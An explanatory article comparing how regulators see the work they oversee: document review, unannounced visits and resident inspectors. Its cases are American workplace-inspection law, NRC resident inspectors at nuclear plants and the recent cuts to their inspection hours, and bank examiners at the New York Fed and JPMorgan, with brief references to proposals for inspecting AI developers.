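# Resident inspectors, unannounced inspections and document review: how overseers see the work they oversee

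## What an overseer can learn from documents, visits and permanent presence

Overseers are regulators and other supervisory bodies that check how organisations run operations that could injure people or lose their money, such as power stations, mines, banks, slaughterhouses and drug factories. The overseen party is the organisation or, in more recent proposals, the artificial intelligence (AI) system whose work the overseer checks. In document review, the overseer reads records, reports and data that the overseen party produces or selects. In direct observation, it sees the work itself or a record of the work that the overseen party could not edit. Most agencies do some of both.

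An overseer that relies on documents alone depends on the overseen party for its evidence. A forged maintenance log with plausible numbers looks just like a genuine one. Even an honest log has gaps, because staff record what the form requires and what they happen to notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, calls this kind of arrangement "grading their own homework" and describes its record in many industries as checkered. The dependence is worse when the overseer has less expertise than the company. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists aviation safety, nuclear power, food and drug safety and environmental protection as fields in which companies know more than the government that supervises them. An official who knows less than the company may not know which documents to ask for.

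### What each method shows

Documents have several advantages over visits. They cover long periods, so a reader can spot a slow drift in a temperature reading over ten years, which nobody standing next to the gauge would notice. They cost little per site. A second analyst can use the same file to test the first one's conclusion, while nobody can rerun a past inspection. Some facts, such as last year's injuries or a decade of exposure to solvent fumes, exist only on paper by the time an overseer arrives. The statute at issue in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case about workplace safety inspections, provided for rules requiring employers to record deaths, injuries and illnesses at work, and their employees' exposure to toxic materials.

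An announced inspection is a visit on a date that the overseen party knows beforehand. The plant can have the right engineers and files ready, which saves everyone time, and the inspector gets a fair view of whatever the plant cannot change before the visit, but does not see an ordinary working day. An unannounced inspection, a visit of which the overseen party has no advance notice, gives a better view of one. In *Barlow's*, the government argued for surprise inspections on the ground that structural defects cannot be hidden or remedied quickly, but many smaller safety details can be altered or disguised in a short time. For example, a plant is unlikely to add a missing fire exit within a week, but workers who leave a machine guard off for speed can put it back in a minute. The same distinction applies well beyond workplace safety.

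Unannounced visits have limits too. The surprise wears off soon after the inspector reaches the gate, but a large site takes hours to walk. The visits also cover only a small part of the year. If inspectors come on four random days a year and a fault lasts one week, the chance that at least one visit falls within that week is about 7.5%.

A resident inspector works for the overseer but is based at the site being overseen, as at American nuclear power plants. Residents see the site during night shifts and in weeks when things go wrong. They can hear staff discuss a problem before anyone has decided how to write it up, and later compare the write-up with what they heard. But one resident sees only a small part of a large plant at any moment, and the overseer pays a full salary to cover one site.

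An inspector on site also learns little without an access right, a legal or contractual entitlement to enter, look, copy, test or question staff. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on how governments might regulate AI developers, calls the popular picture of regulators with desks in company offices somewhat misleading because residence is only an optional part of the approach. The essay puts more weight on extensive rights to information, continuous monitoring and staff who come to know one company well. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* combines presence with access rights in its plan for American and Chinese inspectors inside AI laboratories. They would have broad physical access and read-only access to company communications, worklogs, code and data on computer use.

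Overseers can sometimes observe a site directly without being there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps cameras and seals at declared facilities. Uppsala University (2026) compared how inspectors verify treaties and found that institutions like the IAEA use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of treaty parties inspecting each other. A sealed camera counts as direct observation as long as the plant cannot edit what it records, but checking a data feed that the plant assembles is document review, even if the data arrive in real time.

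### The right to enter

American court rulings help show where a right of access comes from and how far it reaches, because the courts have had to weigh the value of surprise inspections against a business owner's privacy. On 11 September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) entered the customer area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. The company's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant and, because the inspector had none, refused to let him into the working areas.

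The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three. The statute let inspectors enter any workplace "without delay and at reasonable times", examine its machines and materials, and question employees privately. But the Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes, so OSHA needs the owner's consent or a warrant or its equivalent. The Secretary of Labor had objected that an owner who refused entry could correct or hide violations while the inspector got a warrant. The majority thought this a small problem. It expected most owners to consent, and if one refused, a judge could issue an *ex parte* warrant, granted without hearing the owner, so that the inspector could return unannounced.

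The agency also did not have to show any reason to suspect a violation. It could get a warrant by showing that a neutral plan had selected the business, for instance one based on where employees in various industries work and how often the agency wants to inspect. Justice Stevens, dissenting, found this incoherent because the Constitution allows warrants only on probable cause, which a routine inspection by definition lacks. He would have upheld the inspections as reasonable without a warrant. The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, since both would let OSHA inspect firms that nobody suspects. The majority required a warrant because it was concerned that inspectors in the field would otherwise decide for themselves whom to search and when.

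Congress had dealt with that concern differently for mines. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), an inspector was checking whether a stone company had corrected 25 earlier violations at its quarries. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped the inspection and demanded a warrant. The Court held that the inspector didn't need one. The mine safety law required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, set out the standards that operators had to meet, and banned advance notice. An owner therefore knew that inspectors would come and what they would look for, but not on which day. The majority considered this regularity an adequate substitute for a warrant. The Court also deferred to a Senate report on the "notorious ease with which many safety or health hazards may be concealed" after a warning. If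 an operator refuses entry, inspectors do not force their way in, but the Secretary of Labor can ask a court for an injunction.

The number of industries that fall under the mining rule is less settled. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority counted only four that the Court had recognised as "closely regulated": liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Lower courts have added others, including massage therapy in Montana, which the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, accepted.

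*Patel* also bears on document review, since an overseer that relies on documents needs a right to those the overseen party would rather withhold. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotel keepers to show their guest registers to the police on demand, with up to six months in jail for refusing. The Court struck this down because it gave hotel keepers no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty. The city argued that any delay would let hotels falsify the registers, and the majority answered that officers could obtain an *ex parte* warrant or, if they suspected tampering, guard the register until the hearing. The majority in *Barlow's* had also refused to let inspectors search freely through a firm's records without a warrant.

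### From fault to penalty

Once an inspector has access, four things have to happen before a fault leads to a penalty. The inspector sees the fault, recognises it as a fault and reports it, and the agency acts on the report. If each step has a probability, given that the earlier steps have happened, then the chance of a penalty is their product:

P(penalty) = P(sees) × P(recognises) × P(reports) × P(agency acts)

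In an example with invented numbers, a shortcut saves a plant 100,000 and the fine for it is 500,000. A manager who knows the odds and cares only about money will avoid the shortcut if the chance of a penalty, P, is above 20%, because the expected fine, P × 500,000, then exceeds the saving. This assumes for now that the agency always acts.

| Overseer | Sees | Recognises | Reports | Agency acts | Chance of penalty | Expected fine |
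|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reviewer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 45,000 |
| Resident inspector | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | about 65% | 324,000 |
| Resident reluctant to report | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 18% | 90,000 |

The document reviewer does not deter the shortcut, and better training would not help. Only one fault in ten is visible on paper, so even a reviewer who recognised and reported every visible fault would catch 10% of all faults. The diligent resident deters the shortcut easily. The reluctant resident sees and recognises just as many faults but fails to deter it, because three in four go unreported. In this example, a resident has to report about 28% of the faults he or she recognises for the plant to comply.

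The reluctant resident narrowly fails to deter the plant. The threshold is 20% only if the plant keeps its 100,000 even when the agency catches it. If the agency also made the plant pay that back, the threshold would drop to just under 17%, and the resident's 18% would be enough. With a fine above about 1.1 million, even the document reviewer would deter the plant without a single visit, though that may be more than a small operator can pay or a court will impose. The example also leaves out the harm a fault can do before anyone is fined, which matters more for a mine than for a hotel register.

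The assumption that the agency always acts is optimistic. If it acted on fewer than about 31% of the diligent resident's reports, the chance of a penalty would fall below 20% again, and the money spent on residence would add no deterrence. Akella and Cannon similarly argue in *Strengthening the Weakest Links* that catching more poachers does little to discourage poaching while courts convict few of them. *The Weak Probability of Punishment for Environmental Offenses* (2016) estimates the yearly chance of a criminal case by the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1983 and 2013 and finds it extremely low. That estimate covers only criminal cases, and the article also cites many studies in which environmental offences fell after fines or other penalties, so it does not show that the agency's inspections deterred nobody.

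### Observer effect, familiarity and capture

The probabilities in the table also depend on the relationship between inspector and site. One reason is the observer effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing or guessing that one is watched. This helps deterrence, since it can make a crew follow the procedure at least while an inspector is present, but it makes the visit less reliable as evidence, because the inspector sees the plant run better than it does on other days. Announced visits are affected most. Residents may be affected less, because people tire of performing for a colleague they meet every morning, but a crew can also learn a resident's habits and take shortcuts when the resident is away. The effect also extends to documents, since people who know that a regulator will read a log write it with that reader in mind.

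The familiarity effect is a fall in what an inspector notices or reports after long or repeated contact with one site, whether or not the inspector intends to favour it. It can weaken both recognition and reporting. An inspector who worried about a damp patch under a valve in the first month may no longer see it as a problem by the second year. An inspector who has come to trust the shift supervisor may accept a promise to fix the valve by Friday instead of reporting it. The valve may well be fixed by then, perhaps sooner than it would have been after a formal citation. This makes the effect hard to measure, because a drop in reports can mean that the inspector has become more lenient or that the plant has improved.

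Regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, is different and does not require long contact with any site. Lobbying or the hope of a job in the industry can capture senior officials who have never visited a plant, and those officials can stop a case that a diligent resident has reported. In the example, capture at the top would lower the fourth number but not change the inspector's own three.

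Rotation, which means moving inspectors between sites after a fixed time, is meant to counter familiarity. It brings in someone who still notices the damp patch and owes the supervisor nothing. It does little about a captured agency, because the next inspector reports to the same superiors. A newcomer also does not yet know the plant, and so may miss more faults. Suppose a new resident recognises only half of the faults in view but reports nine in ten of those. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. That is a little over half the chance with the experienced and diligent resident, and twice the chance with the reluctant one.

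## Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, first stationed inspectors at plants in 1978 and has since had to weigh their knowledge of a plant against the fresh view of a newcomer. Before then, its inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants, each to check a specialty such as fire protection or security. They spent only about 25% of their time on site, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Travel, preparation and report-writing took up the rest. Inspectors also spent much of their time on site reading records, so they could visit a plant and see little of the work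 there.

### From regional visits to resident inspectors

Between June 1974 and October 1976, the agency tried basing an inspector near a cluster of reactor sites, instead of at a regional office, at each of two locations. In *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980) recorded that inspectors spent more time on site, knew the plants better and kept the agency better informed about problems. The trial gave no clear evidence that inspectors lost their objectivity, though with only two locations it could easily have missed a modest loss.

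In April 1977 the NRC compared five arrangements in a study, NUREG-0425. It could keep its regional inspectors, base inspectors near clusters of plants as in the trial, put at least one full-time inspector on each site, keep inspectors on site around the clock, or do that and also keep an inspector in the control room around the clock. The study recommended full-time inspectors on site, which would more than double the time inspectors spent at plants and cost about 30% more than the existing programme. Round-the-clock presence would add more hours, but the NRC judged that it would cost much more without making inspectors proportionately more useful.

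Accounts differ on how objectivity affected that choice. Callan's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) listed objectivity among the full-time option's advantages. Greher and colleagues wrote that the NRC knew this option carried the greatest risk to objectivity, because most sites would have a single inspector who dealt with the company every day. The agency hoped to reduce the risk by choosing mature people, keeping them in touch with regional supervisors and limiting how long they stayed.

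The first 20 residents moved to their plants in the summer of 1978. A House committee thought some loss of objectivity was a "natural outgrowth" of frequent contact with the operator, and it questioned whether one person could know enough to oversee a whole plant. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the NRC came under pressure to inspect more, and in July it approved at least two residents for most sites. The agency had trouble finding people fast enough. That September it had 40 inspectors on site against a goal of 49, and it planned to have 157 a year later. Budget limits kept it from putting two at every site for some years, but today every operating plant has at least two.

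Residents spent over half of their time inspecting, compared with about a quarter for regional staff. It is less clear whether this made plants safer. The operating companies, which the NRC calls licensees, told interviewers in 1979 and 1980 that they liked having residents but would not say that residents improved safety. They did think that residents might make the public more willing to accept nuclear power, which would give the companies a reason to favour the programme whether or not it improved safety.

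### What residents do

Resident inspectors visit the control room to read the operators' log entries and watch them operate the plant, according to a 2022 NRC description of the programme. They also walk through the plant to look at equipment and observe tests and repairs, and they talk to employees, some of whom bring them allegations about safety. Some inspections take place at night or on weekends. When something goes wrong, the resident gives the agency its first assessment. The NRC publishes residents' findings in quarterly reports.

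Much of this work is comparing the company's records with the plant. Residents read corrective action documents, in which a company records its problems and fixes, and check that the fixes were made. According to Greher and colleagues, residents moved around without an escort, found documents without help and contacted anyone they needed to, so a company had little chance to steer them.

The companies also benefit from this closeness. They told the interviewers that they could discuss technical problems more readily with a resident inspector, who also explained NRC rules to them. This probably gets some problems fixed sooner, but an inspector who has helped an engineer interpret a rule may find it awkward to cite the same engineer for breaking it.

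Residents are generalists. Regional specialists still visit to inspect matters such as welding, radiation protection and security, partly because the committee doubted how much one person could know. The NRC had about 150 residents in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

The NRC grades inspection findings by safety significance, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, reviewed ten years of findings about how well companies identify and fix their own problems. Inspectors made 972 such findings, of which 12 were White. None of the 12 came from the team that visited each plant every two years to examine this subject. King concludes that resident and regional inspectors are more likely to catch significant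 failings during daily inspections and yearly follow-ups. The findings suggest that a scheduled team visit is a poor way to find the more serious faults, though 12 cases are few and the paper does not separate the residents' findings from those of their regional colleagues.

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted inspections, and Green findings fell to a low in 2020 before rising again through 2024. The rise was larger for faults that inspectors identified than for "self-revealing" faults, which come to light without an inspector because they affect equipment or operations. If the plants had got worse after 2020, self-revealing faults would probably have risen as well. The pattern is consistent with inspectors finding less when they could inspect less, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the NRC had also changed how it applied its reporting threshold in the preceding years.

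That threshold matters because two inspectors who see the same fault may not both write it up. The NRC's regional offices differed widely in how many Green findings they documented, and the gap was largest in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 helped narrow it, but King warns that the effect of the training fades as new inspectors replace old ones. The chance that a fault gets reported therefore depends partly on which office an inspector works for, even if the inspector isn't on good terms with anyone at the plant.

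### Keeping residents objective

Residents usually live in the communities around their plants, so some of their neighbours work there. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. GAO describes a case in which the NRC suspended a regional inspector for 30 days without pay and barred him from inspecting a utility's plant after he accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from one of the utility's employees.

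Greher and colleagues called having a second resident at the site the best protection against a loss of objectivity, presumably because a resident who lets a fault pass has a colleague who may have seen it too. By 1983 some regional offices had also begun sending supervisors to plants every month instead of every quarter, and changing a resident's supervisor every three years. Some sent residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time. Most of the 21 residents whom GAO interviewed favoured these temporary assignments. One said that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean, which is hard to do without seeing other plants.

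The NRC also gave supervisors written criteria for judging residents' objectivity, which GAO reproduced. A resident should independently verify what the company says and avoid repeatedly using strong language that shows hostility to the company or defensiveness about it. These criteria seem sensible, but the list also favoured residents who generally agreed with regional managers about how serious an event was and who supported the managers' final decisions. If the managers were too lenient, a resident who told them so would look less objective by this measure.

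The best-known safeguard is the limit on a resident's tour at one site, which the NRC has changed repeatedly:

| Date | Limit on time at one site |
|---|---|
| By 1980 | Three years |
| 1981 | Five years |
| 1982 | Five years, with extensions case by case |
| 1984 | No fixed limit |
| 1988 | Five years as the desired maximum |
| 1998 | Planned start of a seven-year pilot, phased in case by case |
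| By 2022 | Seven years |

Money and staffing drove many of these changes. In 1981 high inflation and mortgage rates made moving expensive for inspectors, and many were leaving. The NRC had also concluded that objectivity had not been a problem. The seven-year pilot came out of a budget proposal to save $1.75 million by suspending relocations for two years. Callan, then the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, wrote that experience showed the five-year limit had helped to keep residents objective, but his paper has detailed tables on staffing and no data on objectivity. In 2025 the commissioners voted on a staff paper, "Recommendation to Increase Resident Inspector Tour Length" (in the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers*), so seven years may no longer be the limit.

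Tours also have a four-year minimum. In *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024), a chapter of its inspection manual, the NRC asks regional offices to count the residents who have exceptions.

### The price of rotation

By 1983 the NRC planned to relocate every resident at least once every five years, but it had not yet made anyone move because it feared that many would resign. Federal allowances did not cover the full cost of relocation, and the NRC estimated that a resident would lose about $7,700 on average. GAO advised the NRC to encourage periodic moves but drop the compulsory limit.

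GAO worried that rotating inspectors between plants would lead experienced people to leave. When the NRC began assigning regional inspectors to plants, it lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors in a year, compared with 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been told they would move to a site or expected to be. This is only a rough guide to the effect of rotation, because these inspectors faced a move from a regional office to a resident's job, not from one plant to another. Replacing inspectors was slow in either case, since a new one needed 18 to 24 months of training.

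Even a resident who agrees to move is less useful for a while, because plants and operating procedures vary. Residents told GAO that they generally needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a site, which is 20% to 40% of a five-year tour and between a third and two-thirds of a three-year tour. Some added that after a couple of years, isolated deficiencies they had noted early on began to form patterns that led them to deeper problems. Time at a site can therefore improve an inspector's ability to recognise faults, although the familiarity effect works in the opposite direction.

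GAO also found that Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without compulsory moves, and that its regulator had not identified any potential case of lost objectivity. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a regulator that seldom tests for lost objectivity is unlikely to find it. GAO acknowledged that the NRC's own tests were limited.

In January 1984 the NRC took GAO's advice and stopped setting a fixed length for tours. Four years later its managers went back to a five-year maximum. They wanted a fresh look at each plant and a supply of experienced inspectors who would eventually bring what they had learned to the regional offices and headquarters.

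Callan shows that turnover among resident inspectors rose between 1994 and 1997. In 1997 junior residents had spent an average of 1.36 years at their current site, down from 1.79 in 1994, and senior residents had spent 2.13 years, down from 2.33. In the 1997 fiscal year 39 people left the programme, or 22.3% of it, compared with 19 people, or 11%, in 1994. Seventeen of the 39 left the NRC altogether, only one of them to retire. To fill the gaps, the agency often sent trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying as inspectors while working as residents.

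Rotation does not explain all of this. If every resident stayed for the full five years and new ones arrived at an even pace, the average time at the current site would be 2.5 years. The junior residents' average was little more than half that, so many of them must have left long before the limit applied. Some became senior residents and others took different jobs at the agency. An internal review in 1994 had heard complaints about the five-year rule, but also about pay, relocation costs and career prospects. Callan's figures suggest that a maximum tour matters less when people leave early anyway. A plant whose residents change every two years is more likely to lack NRC inspectors who know it well than inspectors who see it afresh. Regulators who keep examiners inside large banks also have to balance familiarity against a fresh view.

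### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

The NRC has recently kept its resident inspectors but cut the inspections that they and their regional colleagues carry out. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up nuclear deployment, required the agency to identify improvements to its inspections. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed it to revise its reactor oversight "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

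From July 2025, inspectors aimed for the minimum number of checks in each procedure, where they had previously aimed for an average between the minimum and the maximum. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a much larger revision, mostly along the lines that King had proposed in February. His paper compares the baseline inspections, those that every plant receives whatever its record, before and after the changes:

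| Area | Hours per site per year, before | Hours under the staff's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance data and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

That is a cut of 38%. The commissioners then made two changes to the plan, which Herrera (2026) sets out in *Staff Requirements*, the memorandum of their decision. The staff had wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, and the commissioners made it every three years, which saves about another 117 hours a year. They also kept the team inspection of how companies fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work. It will take place every three years, with two inspectors instead of four. In training slides, the NRC puts it at 105 to 121 hours per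 visit, or 35 to 40 hours a year. If nothing else in the plan changed, the total cut is closer to 42%, although the NRC (2026) still gave 38% in its press release the day after the decision.

Every operating plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, but the plan takes a net 232 hours a year out of the residents' own baseline inspections at a site. Officials' assurance that the cuts would not affect on-site inspectors, reported before the vote in the CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), is therefore true only of the number of inspectors. Residents were to spend 40 to 80 of those hours on engineering inspections and about 60 on emergency preparedness, security and other subjects that regional specialists used to cover. The remaining 90 to 130 hours would be a reserve for follow-up inspections and for covering absences. The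 reserve may be larger now that engineering inspections take place only every third year. The commissioners also ordered training to prepare residents for the specialists' work.

Some of the changes affect how much the NRC sees for itself. The staff proposed dropping a quarterly requirement to observe the control room, reasoning that residents already watch operators there during other inspections. They also proposed ending the separate procedure for verifying performance indicators, which are data that companies report about their own plants, and moving its important parts elsewhere. Past checks had found few violations. The staff recommended fewer hours for reviewing corrosion by boric acid, a coolant additive that can eat into steel where it leaks. One of the four new radiation protection procedures is designed to be done remotely, because its checks already relied almost entirely on documents.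 That seems reasonable for dose calculations, but a general shift toward remote inspection would be in tension with the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2024), the manual chapter that described on-site inspections as "the most effective and preferred method".

The NRC now tests plant security with mock attacks, using adversary forces that it provides. After the current three-year cycle, it plans instead to watch a single exercise that the company runs, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Inspectors will still observe the guards directly, but the company will have more control over the mock attack the guards face.

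The NRC also raised the threshold for documenting a finding. Under the staff's plan, a fault must have some actual impact to appear in an inspection report as a Green finding. An error that unexpectedly shuts down the reactor qualifies. One that could make the plant less reliable later counts as minor, as does a loss of safety margin that leaves equipment operable. Companies must still correct minor violations. But much of a resident's advantage over someone reading accident reports is the ability to give early warnings, and fewer of these will now reach the public. King mentions a formal non-concurrence within the agency over the new threshold, and the sign-off sheet shows that the official who signed for Region III, one of the NRC's four regions, did not concur.

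### The dispute over the cuts

The NRC mainly argues that plants have become safer. The yearly number of accident precursors (events or faults that raise the risk of serious damage to the reactor) has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Since 2020, unplanned reactor shutdowns have occurred at roughly half the rate of the century's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings above Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, though the staff attribute part of that drop to changed security thresholds. Over the same 25 years, the hours needed for inspection fell by only about 7%.

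These are good reasons to think that plants improved, especially since shutdowns are hard to hide or dispute. They are weaker reasons to think that plants need less inspection, because the plants improved while the NRC was inspecting each site for around 2,000 hours a year, and nobody knows how much they would have improved with 1,200. The NRC's staff acknowledge that they cannot work out exactly how many hours effective oversight requires.

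Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, made a related case in a video for staff that Nilsen describes. He argued that the agency spends a lot of time on security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness, where companies have good practices and inspectors find little. Such inspections may indeed be a waste of time, but inspectors may also find little because the plant keeps things in order for them, in which case faults will appear once they stop coming. The only way to tell which is true is to inspect less and see what happens, which is roughly what the NRC is now doing at all of its plants at once. A trial at some plants first would have been safer and more informative.

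The staff acknowledge that without large teams that examine a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss latent faults, and that with fewer inspections they may be slower to notice early signs of declining safety. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that before the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima, Japan's government and the plant's owner had colluded for years, including through self-inspections that overlooked safety problems. She and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, are more worried about White House control over the agency than about the number of inspection hours. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed, but the employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

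The NRC can restore inspection hours if safety declines, but it would need enough staff to do so. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The Commission also wants to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work. Resident posts have been less affected. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffed in 2025, which the NRC described as an improvement on earlier years. New types of reactor may have no resident inspectors. The staff have left that question open while they design a separate programme for these reactors.

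The agency plans to assess the new system by December 2028. A fall in findings will not show that the cuts were safe, because the higher threshold will reduce the number of Green findings even if the plants don't change, and inspectors with fewer hours will probably find less. Shutdowns and accident precursors are better measures, but they reveal a problem only after something at the plant has gone wrong.

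## Examiners stationed inside large banks

American bank regulators also station staff inside the organisations they oversee, in larger numbers than the NRC does. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, had about 65 examiners and related staff working on site at JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank. That figure comes from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on trades that lost the bank at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, oversees the holding companies that own such banks and has also kept examiners in their offices.

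Adding resident examiners does not necessarily let them see more of a bank's work. A nuclear inspector can notice a leaking valve while walking through the plant, but a bank examiner has to read the file to tell a bad loan from a good one. Resident bank examiners therefore spend much of their time reviewing documents, at desks near the people who wrote them. Sitting nearby makes it easier to ask what a number means, but it may also make it harder to insist on an answer.

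### How the teams work

Regulators first stationed examiners at the largest banks to observe day-to-day business, according to Banking Exchange's *Beneath the Resident Examiner Shift*. Examiners for smaller banks work from field offices. In 2008 the OCC had about 1,400 of these examiners, 68% of its examination force, in 49 field offices and 24 satellite offices, according to its *2008 Annual Report*. Each large or midsize bank had a resident team that worked on it full time.

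A regulator can supervise a bank from its returns, the standard financial reports that banks submit at set intervals. Returns make it easy to compare banks. A resident team can also ask for the internal reports that the bank's managers use.

At JPMorgan the OCC's team read the routine reports that went to the bank's board, managers and auditors. It also ran about 60 examinations a year, each on one part of the business. An examination took three to six weeks, so between three and seven would have been under way at any time. The OCC then sent senior managers a Supervisory Letter. The bank had to fix any problem the letter listed as a "Matter Requiring Attention", but was only encouraged to fix those covered by a "recommendation".

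Examiners could demand a lot of information, but they had to know what to ask for. They rarely looked at individual trading positions and could see them only by making a specific request to the bank. Even routine reports depended on the bank's cooperation. In early 2012 the investment bank stopped sending examiners its daily profit-and-loss reports. According to the OCC, the bank said its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had ordered the halt because he thought the agency was getting too much information. The bank also mentioned leaks, for which the OCC was not responsible. The examiners asked for the reports back and were receiving them again in less than a week.

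### Deference at the New York Fed

The best-known evidence that bank examiners defer to banks comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). In 2009 it commissioned David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review the lessons of the financial crisis. He interviewed dozens of New York Fed employees on the understanding that the results would stay secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

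Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's culture. Managers decided by consensus and put findings through layers of vetting that weakened them, and examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting superiors. Several people believed that supervisors deferred too much to banks and therefore looked for problems less aggressively and followed up less forcefully. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) adds that one supervisor described his experience as regulatory capture.

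Supervisors with offices in major banks lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). They found it demoralising when a bank complained about intrusion and their senior managers did not back them. They also relied on good relationships with bankers and often thought a non-confrontational style helped, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*.

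Most of these problems affect whether an examiner reports a fault and whether the agency acts on it. An examiner who moved to an office across town would still have had the same managers and the same vetting. Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up, and then encouraging them to do so. His interviews are good evidence of what the staff thought had gone wrong, but they cannot show whether visiting examiners would have deferred less. Staff looking back on a crisis also have some reason to blame their superiors.

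The complaint returned in 2014 with the release of recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made of her colleagues. Segarra had also sued the New York Fed, which rejected her allegations. In an opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing that year, one speaker cited former employees' reports of internal struggles and undervalued expertise in the teams that examined JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. The speaker contrasted these reports with a Fed official's assurance in 2011 that supervisors raised significant concerns "forcefully" with senior bankers. Allegations by people in dispute with a former employer are weaker evidence than a report the New York Fed commissioned itself, but they describe much the same problem five years later.

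### The London Whale

The OCC's failure at JPMorgan is better documented, because the Senate subcommittee collected nearly 90,000 documents and interviewed examiners as well as bankers. The losses came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of excess deposits. Part of the office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The bank called this part the Synthetic Credit Portfolio and described it as a hedge, meant to gain when the bank's loans went bad. The face value of its positions grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The name "London Whale" arose because the traders worked in London and their trades were large enough to disturb world credit markets.

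JPMorgan told the OCC very little about the portfolio. None of the portfolio lists that the office gave the agency between 2007 and 2012 named it. The OCC later traced the first explicit mention to a routine risk report of 27 January 2012, when the portfolio had already lost nearly $100 million. At a quarterly meeting four days later, the office's chief financial officer, John Wilmot, told examiners that its trading book, which was mostly this portfolio, would shrink. He later said that he had meant only the book's risk-weighted assets, which help determine how much capital a bank needs, and that he had not known how the traders planned to reduce them. The traders had already proposed buying more derivatives to do so.

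Some regular reports also stopped coming. The office began issuing its own monthly management report in January but did not send it to the OCC for four months. Its valuation reports for February and March did not arrive either. The OCC did not notice either gap until newspapers wrote about the trades on 6 April. When an examiner then asked for the missing valuation reports, the bank sent them the same day.

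The OCC meanwhile had a good deal of evidence that it did not use:

| What the OCC received | When | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of eight breaches of the office's limits on losses in a market crisis, which the bank attributed to "synthetic credit" | January to June 2011 | Asked why, got no details and did not press |
| News that the office had made an unexpected gain of about $400 million | Late 2011 | Did not ask how |
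| Notice of a new risk model that would cut the office's measured risk by about half | January 2012 | Did not ask how the model could do so |
| Notice of breaches of all five types of risk limit that covered the portfolio | January to March 2012 | Apparently nothing |
| An internal audit report that mentioned a plan to expand the derivatives book | March 2012 | Dismissed it as out of date and contrary to what Wilmot had said |

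The audit report counts against the expectation that personal contact will correct the paper record. In this case, the examiner believed a misleading conversation over a document that supported the right conclusion.

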